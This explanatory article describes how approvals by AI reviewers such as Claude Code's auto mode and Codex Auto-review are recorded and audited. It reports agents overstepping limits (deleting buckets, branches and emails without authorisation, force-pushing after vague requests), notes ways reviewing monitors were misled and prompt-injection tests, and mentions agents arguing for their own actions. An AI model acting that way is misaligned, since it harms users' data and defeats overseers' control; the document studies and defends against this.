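# Decision logs and audit trails for approvals made by AI systems

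## When an AI system approves, and what an approval record is

An approval is a decision that lets a proposed action go ahead. A manager approves a payment, an engineer approves a colleague's change to a program, an administrator confirms a deletion. In 2026 software companies handed many such decisions to AI systems, mostly in programming, where people already work with AI agents. These are programs built on a language model that run commands, edit files and call other services on a user's behalf. An agent can propose more actions in an hour than most users will read carefully. If an approved action causes harm, someone has to find out what the AI system decided, which model made the decision, when, on what input and for what stated reason. They have to get this information from the approval record, which is everything stored about that decision.

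The acting agent is the AI system that proposes an action and carries it out if approved. The AI reviewer is the model, or system built on a model, that decides whether the action may go ahead. Both can come from the same company and even run on the same model. The provider is the company that supplies the model or AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own operations.

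### What counts as an approval

The running example is an invented case. A user tells a coding agent to "clean up the old backups". The agent lists the company's storage buckets (named containers for files in a cloud service), picks one because its name suggests old backups, and proposes to delete it. The AI reviewer approves at 14:03:07, and the agent deletes the bucket two seconds later. Three months later, an engineer tries to restore a database but can't, because the copy needed was in that bucket.

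The approval in this case is the decision at 14:03:07. The deletion at 14:03:09 is a separate event, and either can happen without the other. A command can crash after its approval, and an agent can delete a bucket that nobody approved. Advice leaves the decision with someone else. If the AI reviewer had warned the user that the bucket might hold live backups and left the choice to the user, the user would have been the approver. A monitor watches actions and raises an alarm while the actions continue. In practice, an AI reviewer is an approver if the action cannot run when the reviewer fails to answer.

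AI systems also approve code changes. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), an AI reviewer can now approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. This system, GreenLight, is an open-source version of RADAR, which Meta uses to merge low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. Among systems that approve single actions, the two best documented are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

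### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is a coding agent that originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (25 March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that over time many stopped paying close attention to what they were accepting. Auto mode replaces the user with an AI reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

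Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first checks its allow rules, which include a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, and any rules the user has written. It sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

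The classifier works in two stages. The first stage produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), either yes to block the action or no to allow it. This stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs, and the approval comes with no reasoning. If the answer is yes, the classifier goes over the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. Both stages start from the same system prompt, which is the standing instructions placed ahead of the material a model is to work on. Anthropic ships the classifier's instructions as a fixed template with three slots, where a deployer can describe its trusted systems, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions.

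When the classifier blocks an action, the acting agent receives the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person if one is present.

When an acting agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, the classifier checks the task before the subagent starts and again after it finishes. The same model performs both checks, but only the first is an approval, because it can block the delegation. The second is advisory, since a bad verdict only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

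Anthropic published error rates along with the design. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. They missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager actions. That sample is small because Anthropic could only collect it from sessions in which an agent had attempted something dangerous. The two stages also missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out of the company.

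The reasoning stage accounts for much of the 17% miss rate. The one-token filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

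The running example involves the same kind of error, and Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes two similar ones. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a delete for every remote branch that matched a pattern. In the other, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Anthropic designed auto mode to block both.

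In later figures, the AI reviewer compares more favourably with people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that the acceptance rate for permission prompts had risen to 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do push back on larger questions. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

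The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so the 13.6% may be lower than it would be on people's own systems. The 89% does not replace the March figure, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than a vague request that might or might not cover a deletion. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

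Miss rates vary more in tests built to defeat the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it in response, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an online write-up from Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports that 81.0% of the dangerous actions got through in a test on 128 ambiguous permission scenarios. Many of them were file edits that auto mode does not send to the classifier. Because the scenarios were chosen for their ambiguity, the result can't be generalized to ordinary traffic, though ordinary requests such as "clean up the old backups" can also be ambiguous.

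Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when a person works in the terminal or the VS Code editor. The default classifier model was Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5. In many sessions, the check runs on a server as part of the agent's own model requests, and Claude Code denies the action if the server returns no verdict. The classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage by default, so a reviewer of this type would have approved the deletion in the running example only if it mistook the user's vague request for specific permission.

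Some deployers still have people approve some actions. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial by auto mode, and that one engineer there goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs its acting agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. To do more, the agent has to ask, and until April 2026 a person had to answer unless the user had switched the limits off or written a rule in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing that person with a second Codex agent whose only job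 is to judge these requests.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the acting agent requests approval when it reaches the boundary of the sandbox. Codex sends the request to the reviewing agent with a compact transcript of the session. The reviewing agent can look up missing context through read-only checks, though it rarely does, and then returns a decision with a rationale. Approved actions run. After a denial, the acting agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. OpenAI describes the arrangement as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the limits of the sandbox do not change.

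A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes through Auto-review again. The reviewing agent receives the override as context and may still refuse. The user's approval is then one input to an AI system's decision, so a record that showed only "approved by user" would be wrong about who decided.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The approval rate on real internal requests was 99.1%. On synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material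 that the agent reads. The 90.3% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions.

OpenAI's researchers also found ways to mislead the reviewing agent into approving commands, and they do not expect such a system to offer guarantees. A model hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

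For record-keeping, the approval rates matter as much as the error rates. In OpenAI's snapshot, more than nine in ten actions ran without a decision by an AI reviewer, so no approval record can exist for them. About 99 in 100 of the reviewer's decisions were approvals, nearly all of them routine. At 14:03:07, the bucket deletion looks like any other approval that afternoon. A deployer that kept detailed records of blocked actions but only a line or two about allowed ones would have little to show the engineer three months later.

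### Logs, audit trails and approval records

A log is a stream of events that a running system writes for any purpose, such as finding faults, measuring speed or billing customers. An audit trail is a set of records that someone has organised and protected so that a third party can reconstruct and check what was done. In the running example, the cloud service might log that a certain account deleted a certain bucket at 14:03:09. That entry shows the deletion but not the approval two seconds earlier. It belongs to an audit trail only if a third party can find it, connect it to the approval and have grounds to trust it.

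An approval record covers one decision by an AI reviewer, whether it allowed the action or blocked it. Blocked attempts belong in the trail because they can change the meaning of a later approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get around it.

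People often rely on two cryptographic tools to decide whether to trust a record. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint. A reader with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can therefore detect a change to the record. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that data, so the signature links the record to whoever holds the secret key.

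Nian and colleagues also separate three words that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from the evidence. The engineer who searches the records after the failed restore is auditing. Whether the search can succeed depends on the system's auditability, and so largely on what the deployer chose to store three months earlier.

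The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what accountability requires, and the paper draws a useful consequence from it. A check against policy can find that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the question is undecidable, meaning that the surviving records cannot settle it. Suppose the company in the running example prohibited deleting any bucket the user had not named. If the deployer kept the approval time and the bucket's name but not the user's words, nobody can establish whether the deletion broke the rule.

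## The questions a record must settle and the fields that settle them

The engineer whose restore failed has a bucket name and a rough date, and needs to answer several questions. What command deleted the bucket? Had the agent tried something similar earlier and been refused? Did a company rule forbid the deletion? Who or what allowed it, and at whose request? Could anyone have edited the record since? A field belongs in an approval record if one of these questions can't be answered without it.

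### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues sort these questions into five dimensions, one for each part that a finished audit should contain: the action, its context, a verdict on whether it complied with a stated policy, the person or component responsible, and some guarantee that the evidence is genuine.

Action recoverability is whether an auditor can reconstruct what happened. A log that records a database call without the query covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable, so the framework separately measures how many relevant actions appear and how many of the required fields the log keeps for each. Lifecycle coverage is whether retries, approvals and handoffs between agents appear as identifiable phases. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of it can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, unless the system writes a marker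 when each phase starts and ends.

Policy checkability is whether the record contains enough to test an action mechanically against a rule. Responsibility attribution is whether the record preserves the whole chain from the user to the service that carried out the action. Suppose one agent delegates a task to another, which picks a third-party plug-in that calls an outside service. A log of only the last call identifies the immediate executor but not the agent that started the task. Evidence integrity is how well the record is protected against undetected changes, on a scale from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed.

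The paper argues that an audit needs all five dimensions and no others. That list depends on how the paper defines a verdict. The distinctions are still useful, because a system can do well on one dimension and fail on another. For example, a deployer can sign every entry in a log that never contained the names of the deleted buckets.

### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

The paper's formal result concerns structural policies, which are rules a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Each policy π has a set of required fields, and its value on a log L, π(L), is comply, violate or ⊥ (undecidable). The result is that π(L) = ⊥ if any required field is missing from every recorded step that could help decide the policy.

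Suppose a deployer logs 50,000 approvals a month with the time, the tool and the verdict, but without the command's arguments. An auditor can still check a rule that every shell command needs a verdict. But rules that protect production buckets, confine deletions to one project or forbid deleting the newest backup all depend on which bucket the command named, so the auditor can't check them with records of this kind, however many there are.

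Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it holds only if the required fields are those without which no verdict is possible. If a rule demands both an approval and a ticket number, a complete record with no approval proves a violation, even if nobody kept the ticket number. Still, whoever designs the record format decides, often months before an incident, which rules anyone can enforce afterwards.

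### Auditable claims

Companies usually make claims about all of an agent's actions, for example that a person approves every external email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework to such claims. A claim is auditable when the relevant records are obtainable and someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable on its own because it specifies none of the four.

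The method comes from assurance engagements, in which an accountant first asks whether the necessary evidence exists and then checks a statement against agreed criteria. Setting the criteria in advance stops either side from adjusting the statement to suit the records.

Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authentic action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every authentic action within its scope, and all of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. Support therefore requires much more evidence than contradiction. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, contradiction also requires the record that should contain the approval to be complete for the period.

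### The email case

Zhao applies the definition to a constructed case about a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The narrower, auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out.

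The relevant records come from the agent, the authorization server, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The agent's configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, but it doesn't show what the agent sent in March, so it can't replace these records.

Email tx-19 conforms. The agent's log lists grant g-5531, and the server recorded that user alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash itself.

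The email tx-23 went to press@example.net two days later, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under alvarez's account, but no grant. The server's log, which is complete for that period, has no grant that covers the email either. The email therefore violates P-7 and contradicts the whole March claim. The finding is narrow, since alvarez may well have wanted to send the email.

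The agent's log for tx-31 records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The correct verdict is undecidable, not a violation, because the grant may have existed. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

The gateway recorded one more email under the agent's account, but the agent's log omits it. The log has a valid signature, but a signature covers only the entries someone wrote. A person may have used the same account, so the sender is unknown and this verdict is undecidable too.

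Zhao did not run an agent or test the method on a real deployment. The proofs assume that the gateway and the server record events accurately and that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter those records. In a small company, one administrator may control all three systems. Still, tx-23 has a direct counterpart in AI review. If a deployer claims that an AI reviewer checks every deletion, a note in the acting agent's log that it received approval is weak evidence, and the reviewer's own verdict, recorded by a system outside the agent's control, is much stronger.

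### Why an approval has to cover the exact arguments

The arguments of an action are the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the name of a bucket. An approval to "delete a bucket" that doesn't name the bucket would apply to any bucket in the account.

Zhao proves a version of this point. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with its arguments, and the independent records leave out one value. The same records would also fit a history in which the person approved a different value or nothing at all. The claim that the policy was followed would be false in that history, so no reliable rule can return "supported" from those records. The same reasoning applies to an AI reviewer. If the record for 14:03:07 lacks the bucket's name, the reviewer may have approved the deletion of a harmless test bucket.

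Arguments can also change between approval and execution. A command may contain a variable whose value the computer fills in only when the command runs. In Claude Code, a permission decision can rewrite the tool's input, so Anthropic warns that the parameters on a decision event may differ from those on the result event. A deployer can detect such changes by storing a hash of the exact arguments with the approval and computing it again when the action runs.

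One approval can cover several actions and still record their exact arguments. Under P-7, one grant may list several documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against the list. Zhao prefers such batches to constant prompts, which may encourage people to approve without thinking. An auditor can likewise check deletions against an approval that names three buckets, but not against one that covers "the old backups".

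### A minimum approval record

These questions lead to the following minimum record, filled in for the bucket deletion with invented values. No standards body has prescribed this list.

| Question | Field | Bucket deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision is this? | Identifier shared by the request, the verdict and the result | dec-4471 |
| Who asked, and through which agents? | User account, session, acting agent, any delegating agent | User 118, session 88, coding agent, no delegation |
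| What did the agent propose? | Tool and full arguments, with their hash | Delete bucket "db-backups-old"; hash 5c1e… |
| What information did the AI reviewer have? | Complete input | Stored copy, including "clean up the old backups" |
| Which rules applied? | Policy and version | Storage policy 3: delete only buckets the user has named |
| Who or what decided? | Type of approver and, for an AI reviewer, the model snapshot | AI reviewer, with snapshot identifier |
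| What was the outcome? | Verdict, including a failure to reach one | Allow |
| What reason did the reviewer give? | Rationale, or a note that none exists | None produced |
| When did it decide, and after what? | Time, sequence number, links to earlier attempts | 14:03:07, event 212, no earlier attempts |
| What happened next? | Result, time and a reference to an independent record | Deleted at 14:03:09; cloud service's log entry |
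| Has anyone altered the record? | Hash of the previous record, and a signature | Both present and valid |

The engineer can settle the policy question with this record. The user's request named no bucket, the agent chose one, and the AI reviewer allowed the deletion although the storage policy forbade it. The cloud service's entry confirms that the deletion took place. The engineer still can't tell whether the reviewer overlooked the rule or took the request as consent.

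The rationale field can contain "none produced" because some AI reviewers, including the one-token stage of Claude Code's classifier, approve actions without writing a reason. A blank field could also mean that the reason was lost or never stored. The type of approver needs its own field because approvals by a fixed rule, a model and a person raise different questions afterwards. Later sections cover input, model identity and rationale, which are harder to record than one row of a table suggests.

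Recording all this doesn't have to slow an agent much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What Claude Code and Cowork export

Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, can send events to a deployer's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common format for logs and measurements. Neither exports anything until someone configures a destination. The event closest to an approval record is the tool decision. Anthropic's October 2026 description of this event for Claude Code lists the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The event also includes an identifier that matches the later result event, so an investigator can connect the approval to its result.

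The source field is the weak point because the value "config" can have any of five meanings: a user's rule matched, company policy applied, the current permission mode allowed the action, the tool is inherently safe, or the request for permission failed. The event doesn't show which. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code reported failed permission requests as "user_reject", so an older entry that appears to record a person's refusal may record a software fault.

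Anthropic has since added a field for the AI reviewer's verdict, and its November 2026 documentation for Cowork lists four values. "Allow" and "block" are the classifier's decisions, "no_verdict" means the check ran without a usable answer, and "unavailable" means the check could not run or finish. Cowork denies the action in the last two cases. A check that fails partway can also end as "block", so some blocks are technical failures. The source field is still "config" for all four values, so an investigator has to read both fields together. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Monitoring* has no verdict field, so in Cowork records from that period, an approval by the classifier can look the same as an approval by a fixed rule.

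Neither product exports the content of an action by default. In Claude Code, one setting exports the text of user prompts and another exports the arguments of tool calls. Even then, the tool-input field truncates any value longer than 512 characters and limits the whole input to about 4,000. If an agent sends a long query to a database tool, the record may omit a deletion at the end of the query. Another setting, also off by default, exports the full requests to the model. It truncates them at 60 KB unless the deployer writes them to files, but it marks the truncation and gives the original length.

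With the current defaults, the bucket deletion would leave an event recording that a shell command ran with the classifier's approval at 14:03:07. The event would not include the bucket's name or the user's request, so a reviewer could not tell whether the approval followed the storage rule. Turning on the two content settings would supply the missing information. Some fields from the table would still be empty, because the October list of fields for the decision event has no rationale, policy version or name for the model that decided. Separate events for model requests do include a model name. Anthropic's September documentation shows that the version of Claude Code is also missing by default.

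That version matters because the check keeps changing. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), on 6 November 2026 Claude Code stopped falling back to its built-in classifier in some configurations when the server could not check a call. It now asks the user or denies the action, unless the deployer chose to keep the built-in classifier, so two deployers who both report that "auto mode approved it" may have used different checks.

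### What Codex exports

Codex also leaves export off by default. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its tool-decision event records whether Codex approved or denied an action and whether the decision came from configuration or the user. The document lists only those two sources, although in March gabec-openai (2026), in *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, had given approvals by the reviewing agent their own source value, "automated_reviewer". An investigator who relied on the documentation alone would not expect that value. In events from before March, a source value of "user" or "config" does not rule out AI review.

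The Codex app displays more than the documented event contains. It can show a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action, and it distinguishes a denial from an aborted or timed-out review. The authorisation assessment would be especially useful for the bucket deletion, because the dispute is about whether the user consented. A deployer should check whether its stored records include that assessment.

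OpenAI advises deployers to leave prompt text out of exported logs unless their policy explicitly permits storing it, since prompts can include source code and sensitive data. However, its account of how it runs Codex internally (OpenAI, 2026) includes a sample configuration with prompt logging switched on. When ordinary security software reports that a process started or a file changed, the security team checks the Codex logs for the original request, the approval decisions and the results. An AI agent does the first analysis and passes it to people for review.

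### Draft standards

Common formats are still drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, publishes two kinds of draft that readers often confuse with standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which is only its author's proposal. A working-group draft is one that an IETF group has agreed to develop, but it can still change or expire.

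The AI Identity Management System (AIMS), a working-group draft from September 2026, covers how agents obtain and use permissions. According to Zhao, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records and does not treat a confirmation in an agent's interface as sufficient authorization. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine its effect, so a system could follow the draft and still have no record of which storage bucket it deleted. Zhao proposes adding the arguments and naming a second system to record each class of consequential action. AIMS leaves the policy model to each deployer, so a shared format would not supply the rule an auditor has to test.

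Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides documentation templates for datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so the templates have no defined field for an approval gate.

ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, is the international standard closest to the subject. It reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Both matter to companies subject to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

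## What counts as the complete input to an approval

The minimum approval record has a row for the AI reviewer's complete input, and the entry for the bucket deletion is "stored copy". The copy helps the engineer only if it contains the right things, and there are at least three reasonable definitions of "complete input".

### Three definitions

The narrowest definition of the input is the request sent by the caller, which is the software that asks for the decision. The request might contain the proposed command, part of the conversation and the name of a policy. Deployers can store it easily because their own software produces it.

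Under the second definition, the complete input is the rendered input plus the settings for the run, such as the limit on how much the model may write. The rendered input is the exact sequence of tokens that the model processes. Before the model runs, software produces this sequence by filling in templates, adding rules and retrieved text, marking where each message begins, and converting the result into tokens.

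The third definition covers every fact the decision should have depended on, whether or not the model received it. If a live database was still writing to the bucket on the morning of the deletion, that fact is part of the input under this definition, even if nobody told the reviewer.

The last two definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, similarly distinguishes what influences a decision from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action, but it is no evidence that the action was right. A copy of the rendered input shows what could have influenced the reviewer, but not which parts did. Ordinary logs have the same gap because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on.

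### The parts of a rendered input

The user types only a small part of what an AI reviewer reads. Much of the rest is the system prompt and the reviewer's policy, which can come from several places. In Claude Code, Anthropic divides the policy into four lists: a description of the deployer's environment, hard blocks that nothing can override, soft blocks that a specific request from the user can override, and exceptions. Claude Code merges entries from the organisation's and the developer's settings. A developer's exception can override one of the organisation's soft blocks, so the organisation's settings alone don't show which rules applied.

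A settings file may also contain the placeholder "$defaults", which Claude Code replaces with built-in rules. Anthropic changes those rules from one release to the next, so the same settings file can produce different policies under different releases. If someone leaves the placeholder out of a list, the built-in rules for that list no longer apply. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in effect, and a deployer could store its output with each session.

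The input also includes the conversation and any project instructions. In Claude Code, these instructions are in a file called CLAUDE.md, which both the acting agent and the reviewer read. The record should show who actually wrote each message, because the label "user message" can mislead. When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the agent's instruction appears as the user's message in the subagent's session, so every task there looks as if a user had authorised it. Anthropic gives this as the reason for checking a delegation before the subagent starts.

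*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. In the running example, the user authorised the clean-up, but the bucket's name came from a list that the cloud service returned. Someone who knew only about the authorisation could easily assume that the user had also chosen the bucket.

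Other parts depend on the system:

- Tool definitions tell a model what each tool does and which arguments it takes. A reviewer might reasonably allow a "delete" tool whose definition promises thirty days of recovery and block one that deletes permanently.
- Retrieved documents and memory entries (notes that an agent keeps for later sessions) can change between decisions, so the record needs the text as it stood at the time.
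- Images are easy to lose. Claude Code can export the text that an agent reads from a file, but according to Anthropic it exports no content when the file is an image or a PDF.
- Earlier approvals affect later ones. In Claude Code, a user's approval in conversation covers one action unless the user made it a standing permission. Some of the misses that Anthropic examined in March involved a classifier that took approval of one action as consent to a similar one.

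Finally, software adds text that the user may never see. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any such work and passes the result to the classifier. When a user overrides a denial in Codex, OpenAI's software inserts a marker into the conversation to notify the reviewing agent.

The provider can also add text, and the deployer may have no way to record it. Anthropic's description of what the classifier receives covers only the requests that Claude Code sends itself. It doesn't cover reviews done by Anthropic's server, because Claude Code sends no separate classifier request for those. A deployer that saved every outgoing request in full would have the complete input under the first definition, but only the provider could save it under the second.

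### Files, scripts and web pages

Suppose the agent had proposed to delete every bucket listed in a file called old-buckets.txt. If the reviewer received only the file's name, the second definition requires recording only the name. But the file's contents determine which buckets disappear, and someone can edit the file later, so an investigator who opened it three months afterwards might find a different list. The third definition therefore requires copying the contents when the command runs, since the file could change even in the two seconds after the approval.

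A variable in a command creates the same problem. Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation it receives. The agent can then write out the full path and try again. This protects the user and also improves the record, because the target is now in the request, the rendered input and among the facts that matter.

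Scripts are harder because the request to run one may contain only its name. For example, an agent might write cleanup.sh at step 4 and run it at step 14. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the script's contents, which it can do because the earlier command that wrote the file is normally still in the transcript. A record of step 14 alone would omit those contents.

The classifier has less information about a script that existed before the session. The agent may have read the file, but Claude Code removes the results of such reads from the classifier's input. The rendered input could therefore be complete and still contain none of the commands that the script ran.

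Suppose the user had told the agent to follow the clean-up instructions on a web page that has since gone offline. In Codex, the reviewing agent's transcript can include tool outputs, so the page's text may have been part of the rendered input. In Claude Code, the text would not have been part of the input, so the page's address would be enough to reconstruct what the classifier read. Judging the approval would still require the text, because the user's instruction referred to it.

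The safest copy of a web page is the one the agent fetched, since an archived version may be from a different day. Recent versions of Claude Code can export fetched pages if the deployer turns on both tracing and content export. The default limit of 60 KB applies here too, and the export omits any fetch that Claude Code moved to the background partway through.

### Conversations that software has shortened

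A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a long session approaches this limit, most coding agents ask a model to summarise the work so far and then continue from the summary. This is called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), information that the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps.

When an agent's context is compacted, the user's restrictions are among the first things lost. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the restriction was missing from the compaction summary. Across a wider set of tests,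 an average of only 17% of such restrictions survived.

That email experiment used an open-weight model, but frontier models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of the lost detail about its work by rereading its files, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

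Where a rule is stored and which model writes the summary can also affect whether an agent follows the rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, placed the same company rules in different parts of the input and counted how often agents broke them. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which the software preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's instruction and by 45 points for rules in memory. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summary and 53% of the time when it worked from one written by a DeepSeek model.

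All three experiments tested acting agents, so their figures don't carry over to AI reviewers, but the same mechanism can affect reviewers, at least in Claude Code. Its classifier checks the transcript for the user's restrictions each time it reviews an action, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that contained one. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

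The record therefore needs to include both the original conversation and the summary. Suppose the user began the session with "don't delete anything I haven't listed", and a summary dropped that sentence before 14:03:07. If the deployer had kept only the original conversation, an investigator who reran the decision on it might see the reviewer block the deletion. The earlier approval would then look erratic, even though the reviewer had never received the restriction. If the deployer had kept only the summary, nobody would know that the user had set a restriction.

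The record should also identify the model that wrote the summary and the point at which the summary replaced the original. Claude Code can export an event for each compaction, with the time and the approximate number of tokens before and after. An auditor can tell from those numbers how much text was removed, but not which sentences. One method Salle and colleagues tested saves the full history to a file before summarising it. This didn't improve the agents' scores, but an auditor would need that file to see what the summary left out.

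### What auto mode hides from its reviewer

In addition to the information compaction loses by accident, Claude Code's auto mode deliberately withholds some from its classifier. Each request to the classifier includes the user's messages, the project instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out all of the agent's prose, the results of its tool calls, and read-only lookups such as file searches.

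Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the tool results to defend against prompt injection, since a web page that the classifier never reads can't influence it directly. An attacker could still mislead the agent, but the agent would then have to propose an action that the classifier accepted based on the user's messages.

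Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the prose and the tool results made it worse at recognising overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to judge. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose user messages plus tool calls as a compromise. It reported no figures for these variants, and small differences on its 52 overeager actions would mean little.

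OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex, by contrast, receives tool outputs and the acting agent's visible updates, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

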